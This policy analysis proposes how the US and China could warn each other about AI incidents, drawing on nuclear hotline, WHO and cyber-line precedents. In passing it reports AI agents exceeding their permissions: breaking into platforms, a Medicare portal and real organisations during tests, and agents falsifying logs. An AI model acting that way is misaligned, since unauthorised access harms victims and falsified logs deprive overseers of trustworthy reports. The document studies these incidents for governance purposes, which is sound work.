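Only the deception clause requires a developer to report even if nobody has been harmed. Officials could argue that it applied when the Hugging Face agents falsified logs. OpenAI could reply that the agents weren't deceiving their developer, or that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The wording allows both arguments, so whether a company reports would probably depend on how cautious it is.

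The October statement would cover much more if the administration enforced it. For now, the US government learns about most accidents from companies that choose to report them or from victims who complain.

### The decision to notify

Once a government knows about an incident, it has to decide whether to tell the other government. Three thresholds are under discussion. Triolo expects one likely trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan thinks the two sides would focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. In September, Bessent proposed covering incidents that could affect national security.

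This year's incidents show how different these thresholds are. Besides the Hugging Face and visa-form cases, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

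Suppose the developer in each case was in one country and the victim in the other. The entries below are judgements based on public information.

| Incident | Any unauthorised access | Serious physical or economic harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Warn | Probably don't warn: no known physical harm, and the cost is unclear | Probably warn: hundreds of agents attacked a platform that many AI developers use |
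| Medicare statistics, June | Warn | Don't warn | Unclear: a government system, but no known loss of patient records |
| Anthropic's three test breaches, from April | Warn | Probably don't warn | Depends on who the victims were |
| Visa forms, May and August | Probably don't warn: the form was public | Don't warn | Unclear: officials might suspect spying |

Chan's threshold would probably have produced no warnings. It would keep the channel free for emergencies, but a government that waits for serious harm will often be too late to prevent it. Triolo's threshold would have caught three of the four incidents, and officials can apply it quickly because they only have to establish that an agent got in without permission. However, it could produce too many notices. If agents caused 300 minor break-ins a year and three of them mattered, the duty officer would handle 100 notices for every important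 one and might stop reading them carefully.

Bessent's threshold is the hardest to apply. An American official would have to guess what Beijing regards as a threat to China's national security, because Beijing won't explain that in detail. A government reluctant to use the channel would also have an easy excuse, since it could always say the matter didn't look serious enough.

A better rule would combine the first two. An incident that has caused serious harm, or is ongoing and could cause it, would require an immediate call. Any other unauthorised access by an agent would go on a written list that the two offices exchange monthly. The Medicare case would have been on the June list, and nobody would have had to decide whether it was a national security matter.

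Some events should trigger a call however little harm they have done so far. Gomez and colleagues take this idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even one case of smallpox. Their equivalents for AI are help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights and loss of the developer's control. When they tested their full set of criteria on ten incidents, five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for nothing. One of the two alerts was about an agent that had acted against its developer's aims, so officials using a similar list would still disagree about individual cases.

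Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. If either kind of incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she told VOA, communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Karson and Koh would keep attacks attributed to a state out of the channel because such attacks need another forum. That is sensible, since a government won't report its own attack. The two governments could still use the channel for attacks by criminals, whom both want to stop.

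The two governments also have to settle who decides to send a warning. If a minister must approve every warning, it can wait for days and become something to bargain with. If a duty officer decides alone, she may send a mistaken warning or disclose too much. The officer could have standing authority to send a short notice when an incident meets the written rule, and need approval only to share technical details.

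Finally, the governments need a rule for incidents that involve several countries. A Chinese user might run an American model on rented chips in Singapore and lose control of it. The simplest rule is that a government calls if one of its companies built the model, or if one of its citizens or companies was running it. Both governments might report the same incident, but that is much better than each assuming the other will.

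### The message

A first message should be short enough to write in 20 minutes. California's reporting form has only four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. A foreign government would need a little more. For the break-in at the Ohio hospital, the Chinese message might read:

> An AI agent run by a company in our country entered the network of a hospital in Ohio at 14:20 GMT. The company stopped the agent at 15:05, but the agent may have left working passwords behind. Please ask the hospital to change them. We do not yet know the cause and will write again within 24 hours.

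The American officer learns where the problem is, whether it is continuing and what to do, but nothing about the model or how it got in. She also learns what the Chinese side hasn't established. If the cause turns out to be different, the Chinese side can correct the message later, just as companies can amend their first reports under both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this for New York.

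An incident message can be too vague or too detailed to be useful. "A serious AI incident has occurred" would alarm the recipient without helping anyone. A complete technical account would take days to prepare and, if the incident was a break-in, could show the other side how to repeat it. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to factual, technical information and exclude attribution and intelligence. They suggest building a shared template from existing ones, such as the common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The two sides should prepare the template in both languages in advance, so that translators don't have to decide during an emergency whether a Chinese word means an accident or an attack.

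### The recipient

The trade negotiators who run the bilateral dialogue could receive warnings, and they already know each other. But they would have to find an engineer before they could judge whether a message was important. Military officers are used to staffing lines around the clock, and the Pentagon is already designing the American reporting process. However, a warning from a rival's military may look threatening, and military contacts are often the first to be disrupted when relations get worse. The existing Defense Telephone Link between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow when an AI agent is still attacking.

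Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies for the channel. The US State Department would lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry would work with the CAC. They suggest the American office could have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. The CAC has both a Party and a state identity, and they recommend using the state one. Triolo likewise thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

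Neither pair is ready. CAISI's budget is only $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Lee and Hedlin. In China, the ministries can give orders to companies, but many of the best technical people work in private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's records. A Chinese duty officer who received an American question about an agent would need the institute's help to understand it and the CAC's authority to get an answer from the company.

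Each government could begin without waiting for a new agency by keeping two people on duty at all hours, one who knows the technology and one who can reach a minister. They should have a written list of whom to contact for each kind of incident, with the leaders' offices first for anything that affects nuclear weapons.

### The deadline

An OpenAI model got into the Medicare system on 18 June, and Australia received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. Australia is a close American ally, so political hostility can hardly explain the delay.

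It would be useful to know how much of that time passed before OpenAI noticed. If the company took 80 days to discover the access, the problem was detection, and a shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped. If it noticed within a week, the problem was the delay in deciding to tell anyone. The table below makes the favorable assumptions that the company noticed at once and that Washington took one day to pass on the news.

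| Company's deadline | Washington learns | Australia learns | Days sooner than it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days, as in California | 3 July | 4 July | 68 |
| 72 hours, as in New York | 21 June | 22 June | 80 |
| 24 hours | 19 June | 20 June | 82 |

Even California's long deadline would have saved more than two months. But on the public facts, neither state law would have applied, since nobody was hurt and the deception clause probably wasn't met.

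More urgent incidents should have shorter reporting deadlines. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days when someone has died and 15 days for other serious incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The channel could use a similar scale with shorter times, allowing one hour for an attack still under way and 24 hours for serious harm that has stopped. Other incidents could go in the monthly list.

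Each deadline also needs a starting point. New York starts the clock once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This is better than waiting until a company is certain what happened, because a slow investigation could then postpone the deadline indefinitely. For the channel, the clock should start when any official in the sending government knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Reports made this early are often wrong, so the receiving government must be willing to accept corrections without treating them as lies.

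### The reply and the follow-up

The simplest reply is an acknowledgement with a reference number and the name of the person handling the warning. The office could promise to send it within 30 minutes, before anyone has judged whether the warning is correct. If the two sides insist on a fuller answer, lawyers and ministers will want to approve it, and the sender won't know for hours whether anyone has read the message.

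The recipient's promises about what it will not do are the harder part of the reply. International civil aviation investigates near misses without assigning blame, because pilots would otherwise hide them. The two governments could similarly agree not to treat a warning as an admission of guilt or impose sanctions because of its contents. They shouldn't promise immunity for the incident itself, since a government could then attack and send a notice afterwards.

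American domestic policy takes a different approach. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, MeriTalk reported. He is right that companies shouldn't escape liability by blaming their agents. But a company may hesitate to tell Washington about a break-in in China if it expects that Washington will tell Beijing and that a Chinese court will use the message as evidence. Washington's first message to Beijing could leave out the company's identity, and Washington could disclose it later if the victim needs it.

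After an emergency, the two governments should review what went wrong. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A joint review of the Ohio case might take place within 30 days and cover the message, the reply and a timeline. If the timeline showed that the Chinese company had told Beijing after two hours and Beijing had told Washington after nine days, both sides would know which step to fix. The review should not examine the model itself, because then any accident would give one side a chance to inspect a competitor's technology.

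### Why a government might stay silent

A government that sends a warning has to admit that one of its companies made a serious mistake, and may reveal something about the company's technology. If it says nothing, the victim may never trace the incident, or may trace it, assume it was a deliberate attack and retaliate.

Call the chance of being wrongly blamed *q*, the damage from wrongful blame *D* and the cost of disclosure *C*. If a warning would remove the risk of wrongful blame, notifying pays when

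*q* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose being wrongly blamed would do a government 200 units of damage, counting money and diplomatic trouble together, and disclosing the incident would do 15. If the chance of being wrongly blamed is 10 percent, the expected damage from silence is 20, so the government should disclose. It should stay silent if the chance is below 7.5 percent (15 ÷ 200). These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which parts of the channel's design matter.

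| Situation | Expected damage a warning avoids | Cost of disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of wrongful blame | 20 | 15 | Notify |
| 5% chance of wrongful blame | 10 | 15 | Stay silent |
| 5% chance, but a shorter message reveals less | 10 | 8 | Notify |
| 5% chance, plus a 40% chance that the victim discovers the concealment, with extra damage of 20 | 18 | 15 | Notify |
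| 10% chance, but the recipient half-believes warnings, so one reduces it only to 4% | 12 | 15 | Stay silent |

The last row is the most worrying for Washington and Beijing, because each already suspects the other's motives. If a government expects the recipient to disbelieve its warning, it gains little by sending one. The no-sanctions promise and the short message make disclosure easier. Better detection by victims also helps, a rare case where one country's stronger cyber defences make its rival more likely to disclose incidents.

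The formula leaves out the benefit to the victim, since a selfish government wouldn't count it. In practice, such a government should count some of that benefit, because it will want warnings about the other side's accidents too. The formula also treats the government as one person. An official in Beijing might agree that China would gain from a warning and still worry that reporting a national champion's failure would hurt his career. A written rule requiring the report protects him, because he can say he had no choice.

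### False alarms, disguised attacks and leaks

A mistaken warning can do damage if the recipient shuts down a hospital network or a power plant in response. The sender should therefore state in its first message how confident it is, and separate what it knows from what it suspects. The two offices also need an agreed way to withdraw a warning and a way to check that it is genuine, because a hoaxer with a convincing email could otherwise start a crisis. The duty officer who receives a warning should call back on a number she already has before she alerts anyone else.

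Mistaking an accident for an attack is just as dangerous. Christopher LaRoche warned of this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, because the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to an incident. A quick warning makes this mistake less likely, but it also gives an attacker a cover story. A military or intelligence service could deliberately send an AI agent into a foreign network, collect what it wanted and then claim it had lost control of the agent.

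Attackers could undermine the channel by sending warnings too. Suppose 10 percent of cross-border intrusions are deliberate attacks, and governments send warnings about 60 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of attacks. An intrusion that comes with a warning then has less than a 4 percent chance of being an attack (0.02 ÷ 0.56). If attackers send a warning every time, that chance rises to about 16 percent (0.10 ÷ 0.64), and a warning makes the sender look slightly more suspicious than the average intruder.

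The recipient can limit this by judging the sender's conduct after the warning. A sender that has really had an accident will usually help to stop the agent, say which systems it reached and accept a review. A spy will be reluctant to do any of this. One "accident" in a defence contractor's network might be bad luck, but three in a year, all in places with valuable secrets, would be hard to believe. The monthly lists would show whether a company's agents fail everywhere or only where its government has something to gain.

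The remaining danger is leaks. If a warning describes an unrepaired weakness, the recipient's own hackers could use it to find targets, and the same weakness may exist in thousands of other networks. To reduce this risk, the sender can describe the damage first and the weakness only after the software's maker has fixed it. It can also tell the victim directly. California and New York exempt companies' incident reports from public disclosure, but those laws can't bind a foreign government, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on who may read a warning, how long to keep it and whether intelligence agencies may use it.

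The two sides probably couldn't check each other's compliance with the last rule, so each should write its messages assuming the other's intelligence services will read them. The Ohio message would still be suitable, because it contains everything the hospital needs that night and little that a spy could use.

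## Making sure the channel is used: lessons from earlier warning systems

Even a well-written warning is useless if nobody answers the hotline. Rush Doshi, who led the Biden administration's AI negotiations with China, said in May that the real question was "whether the Chinese will use the hotline, which historically they haven't done", as quoted in Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry*. Good examples support his point, but other governments have also failed to communicate when they had promised to, and China has at least once warned Washington when it was not obliged to.

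### The hotline between Moscow and Washington

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how slowly messages travelled between the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union. The following June, the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teletype. They preferred written messages to telephone calls because a tired leader might say something hasty or an interpreter might make a mistake. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) made each government responsible for keeping its end working continuously and for delivering messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either side to report anything.

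The first serious test of the Moscow-Washington hotline was the Six-Day War of June 1967. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) found that neither government used the line during the three weeks while the crisis was building, when it might have helped most. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used it on 5 June, hours after the fighting began. He and President Lyndon Johnson had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

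The best of these exchanges came on 8 June, after Israel attacked an American surveillance ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin that the American forces racing to the ship were not a threat to Soviet forces nearby (eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*). Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel kept fighting. Simon and Simon credit level-headed American officials, more than the hotline, with preventing a clash.

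The equipment rarely caused the delay. President Johnson approved his first reply to Premier Kosygin at 8:47 a.m., and it reached Moscow at 8:59 (Johnson, 1967, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). The next day, about ten hours passed between the Soviet leadership's decision on a message and its transmission. Washington and Beijing could install a fast line and still lose hours waiting for approval.

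### The notification centres

Later agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were more specific. In 1971, alongside the hotline upgrade described in FAS's *Hotline*, they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. From 1988, they gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Most of these notices went through two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry.

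*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how technical staff at the American centre work around the clock, translating incoming messages and forwarding them to the right agencies. They also test the line to Moscow with human contact every two hours. The American negotiators had proposed a wider role for the centres, but the Soviets insisted on nuclear matters only. Despite this narrow start, the centres now also handle notices about conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyber incidents.

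On 11 September 2001, the United States was putting its forces on high alert, which could have alarmed Moscow, and the attack had knocked out the Pentagon's own link. The State Department's centre used the line to send a message explaining the alert and adding, "This is not directed at Russia". No rule required the message, but the staff could send it because the line was working and they used it every day.

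In 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the officers watching the radar, and President Boris Yeltsin spent several minutes considering whether to activate his nuclear briefcase. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have delivered the notice correctly, though they can't prove it. The case does show that a government can receive a warning without passing it to the people who need it.

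The line has also kept working when relations were very bad. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and American officials expected its notifications that year to fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. Yet routine contact between the centres continued, according to *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023). In November 2024, Russia gave about 30 minutes' notice before it fired a new type of missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, according to The Kyiv Independent. The Kremlin said no agreement had required it to give notice (TASS, *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*). The warning made an American officer less likely to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

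### Chernobyl and COVID-19

The centres mostly carry notices of deliberate government actions. Reporting an accident is harder, and the best-known failure is Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation on 28 April, and Moscow made its first public statement that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a country to warn others at risk immediately if a nuclear accident could send dangerous amounts of radiation across a border. The country can warn them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Each government names a contact office, usually its nuclear regulator or emergency agency.

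The convention has not always led governments to report nuclear releases. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive isotope, ruthenium-106, which French specialists traced to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plants were responsible, and no government told the IAEA that it was the source. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so whoever released the material could argue that the duty to notify didn't apply. Governments have this excuse when the duty depends on harm in other countries, and the word "serious" in some descriptions of the AI channel could give them a similar one.

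The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, are stricter. A country has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) if it might be an international emergency. A designated national office must be reachable at all times. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. The government must then give a first reply within 24 hours.

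That last power mattered at the start of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China noticed a public statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked Beijing for information on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence for about a week before a Shanghai team published it on 11 January without official permission. Chinese officials say they informed the world promptly and point out that Wuhan's statement was public from the first day.

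Much of the early delay in reporting COVID-19 happened inside China. Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues, and local officials had reasons to keep bad news from Beijing. But late notification was only part of the cause of the disaster. Many governments did very little in February 2020, after the WHO had declared an emergency on 30 January.

### The cyber line with Russia

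The closest precedent to AI in subject matter is a set of US-Russian cyber arrangements from 2013. The two governments agreed to exchange notices of worrying cyber activity through their risk reduction centres. They also set up a direct phone line between a White House official and a senior Russian security official, and arranged for their computer emergency teams to share technical information. The arrangements didn't place a strict duty to report on either government.

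On 31 October 2016, President Barack Obama used the line to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Russia denied interfering. Stolen emails kept appearing until just before the vote, and in December Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats.

The line worked technically, but Obama was accusing Russia of a deliberate act, which a warning line can do little about. If Washington used the AI channel mainly to accuse China of hacking or distillation, Chinese officials would soon dread the calls and might stop taking them.

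### When Beijing didn't answer

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island without permission. American officials had trouble reaching anyone in authority, and the US ambassador got his first meeting about 12 hours after the collision. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the US government wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

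Washington complained that the Chinese fighter had flown dangerously close in international airspace and that nobody on the Chinese side would talk. Beijing said the American aircraft had turned into the fighter, and that the underlying cause was American spying along China's coast. Doshi counts the incident as a case of China not answering a hotline, but the two defence ministries had no hotline until 2008, so the calls must have gone through other channels.

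The Defense Telephone Link of 2008 was supposed to fix the problem. It connects senior defence officials, but the agreement doesn't require either of them to report anything. The two defence ministers first used it that April for a friendly call. The serious test came on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, but the Chinese military "did not connect the call", according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

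Beijing said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course. It declined Austin's call because, it said, Washington's use of force had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. That reasoning is understandable, since Austin called after the shooting, when he could explain it but not prevent it. But an emergency line exists for moments when the atmosphere is bad. American officials complained that they had no way to prevent a misunderstanding, and the incident ended without one largely because the balloon had already been shot down.

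The 2015 cyber agreement failed in a different way. Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Police and justice ministries on both sides would answer each other's requests about cybercrime and use a hotline for requests that stalled. The security company FireEye found less hacking from China the next year, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement. China denied this and said it was a victim of American hacking.

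Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge whether a theft was *intended* to help a company. The requests and the hotline were more practical, but they depended on each government wanting to help act on the other's complaints. For AI, this is a reason to base the rule on what an agent did and consider the motive later.

### The contacts China suspended

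China has also cancelled whole series of talks over disputes unrelated to their subjects. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing announced eight measures. It cancelled three sets of military meetings, including regular talks on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation on migration, crime, drugs and climate change. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing also suspended the hotline, but the official list didn't include it. The omission made little practical difference, because senior Chinese officers were refusing calls.

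Beijing said the visit had violated China's sovereignty and that Washington was responsible for the consequences. Washington called the suspension of military contacts irresponsible and said it raised the danger of an accident. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of its aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. That period began before the suspension, so the suspension can't have caused all of them. Biden and Xi restored military contacts in November 2023, after 15 months.

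In July 2024, China suspended talks on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, which had been held only once. Its foreign ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had spoiled the political conditions for them. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. Yet that September, China notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon welcomed this as a step in the right direction. No bilateral agreement with the United States required the notice, although China has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009.

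So Beijing will cancel a meeting in protest but still send a notice when silence might be dangerous. Suspending a formal dialogue is a visible protest, while a missed exchange between two duty officers would go unnoticed and do little to punish Washington. This is another reason to keep the incident channel separate from the bilateral dialogue, which Beijing could suspend in a dispute over chips, tariffs or Taiwan.

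### Seat belts for speeding drivers

Beijing's more basic objection to crisis lines is that the United States will worry less about sending aircraft close to the Chinese coast if it knows it can phone after a collision. American officials have often heard this compared to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. China would prefer the aircraft to stay away, and it repeated its opposition to "close-in reconnaissance" even while praising the two militaries' safety talks in Hawaii in May (Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026)).

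The objection has some basis, since people do sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. But American flights continued while China was refusing calls, so refusing them didn't make the United States more cautious. Many Western specialists suspect that calls also go unanswered because a Chinese officer may have no permission to say anything until the Party leadership has decided on a line, which takes time in a crisis.

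Beijing could easily apply the same argument to AI. Most of this year's known incidents involved American models, and a Chinese official might say that a warning channel lets careless companies apologise and carry on. The best answer is that each warning would leave a record. If a Chinese delegate could use that record to show that one American company's agents had escaped five times, the complaint would be much stronger than one based only on newspaper reports.

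### The military talks this autumn

Relations between the two militaries are better than they have been for several years. General Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces facing Taiwan, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, in Canada around the end of August, the first such contact between commanders in two years. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). At the maritime talks in Shanghai later that month, the two sides reviewed how well each had followed the existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027.

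The memorandum on preventing accidents would go further, but how much further isn't public. UDN notes that Beijing's announcement didn't say whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing one or define which events require a call. The White House left the memorandum off its list of summit results. By mid-November, the two governments hadn't published the procedures or said who could activate the channels (Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares*).

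This time, Washington seems to be the slower side. Kommersant, citing unnamed sources in the South China Morning Post, reports that China proposed the memorandum and is keen to have it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what it should cover. According to the same report, experts consider the existing arrangements suitable for a collision at sea but inadequate for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. In early December, the Korea Times still described the text as unfinished.

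If the memorandum appears, an AI negotiator should check which officers can answer a call without asking permission, how quickly they must answer, and whether either side may suspend the line. If the two militaries can agree on those details, the AI negotiators can borrow the wording. A memorandum containing only general praise for communication would be a bad sign for the AI talks, because the militaries have been discussing this for much longer than the AI negotiators have.

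### What went with use

The table compares one test of each system. The ratings are rough judgements, and "political cost" means how much the message would embarrass or expose the government sending it.

| Test | Routine traffic on the line | Technical operators | Political cost | Legal duty to send | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1967 | Tests | Yes | Low for the Liberty notice | No | Used once war began |
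| Risk reduction centre, 2001 | Heavy | Yes | Low | No | Used |
| Russian missile notice, 2024 | Reduced | Yes | Low | No | Used |
| Ruthenium release, 2017 | Some | Yes | High | Arguable | Nobody reported it |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Heavy | Yes | High | Yes | Late and incomplete |
| US-Russia cyber line, 2016 | Some | In part | High for the accused | No | Used; Russia denied the charge |
| Balloon call, 2023 | Little | No, ministers | High | No | Declined |
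| Chinese missile notice, 2024 | Little | Not public | Low | No | Used |

The explanation that best fits these cases is that governments sent messages that carried little political risk, even when nothing obliged them to, and delayed or avoided those that would embarrass them. Eight hand-picked cases can't prove much, and the famous failures are famous partly because their subjects were embarrassing. Still, the pattern is worrying for AI, because a notice admitting a company's mistake is more like reporting Chernobyl than like sending the message of 11 September.

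Legal duties are somewhat more useful than the table suggests. Governments create them mainly for news that nobody wants to send, but they work well for routine news. The United States and Russia exchanged over 25,000 notifications under New START before Russia suspended it. This required traffic kept trained staff in place, and they stayed after the duty ended. War on the Rocks points out that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures, but Russia's suspension of New START shows that a treaty offers only limited protection.

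This favours starting the AI channel with messages that aren't embarrassing to send. If the two offices already exchange a monthly list of 20 minor break-ins, reporting one more won't look like a confession. The line also needs frequent tests. If it were tested only by a monthly call, a fault could go unnoticed for up to a month, compared with two hours on the line to Moscow. A daily automatic test and a monthly call between people would cost very little.

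The State Department's centre could run the American end, or at least train the people who do. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024) reports that the centre has backup sites and was still handling notices about cyber incidents as of December 2024. But its officers know more about treaties than about AI agents. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* also described them as working in six languages, none of them Chinese.

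### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Speed is the difference people usually mention first. An AI agent can copy files from a network in seconds, long before two officers can finish a phone call. But the speed of the line hardly mattered for some of this year's incidents, which went unreported for weeks or months. The hotline's two minutes would be fast enough for nearly any warning between people. If an attack spreads faster than that, each country will have to rely on its own defences, and a call can only help with the clean-up.

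Attribution is a more serious problem. Radar can usually show where a missile came from, and everyone knew which country owned the EP-3. An AI agent's origin may be unclear even to the government that ought to report it. The ruthenium case is the closest match, since several countries could see the effects, outsiders worked out the likely source, and the suspected government denied it. When one government asks the other about an agent, it would have to accept an honest "we don't know yet" as a first answer.

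Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers the comparison with disease. It fits better in one important way, because the first person to notice the problem doesn't work for the people who answer the international line. That person is usually a doctor in an outbreak, and an engineer at a private company when an AI agent escapes. A local official or an employer with reasons to hold back the news can then keep it from moving up, as happened in Wuhan.

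The health rules deal with this by letting the WHO act on unofficial reports and giving the government 24 hours to reply. AI has no equivalent body, and neither government is likely to accept one soon. But the two governments could copy the deadline by promising each other a first reply within a day to any question about an unofficial report, whether from a newspaper, a security company or a worried engineer.
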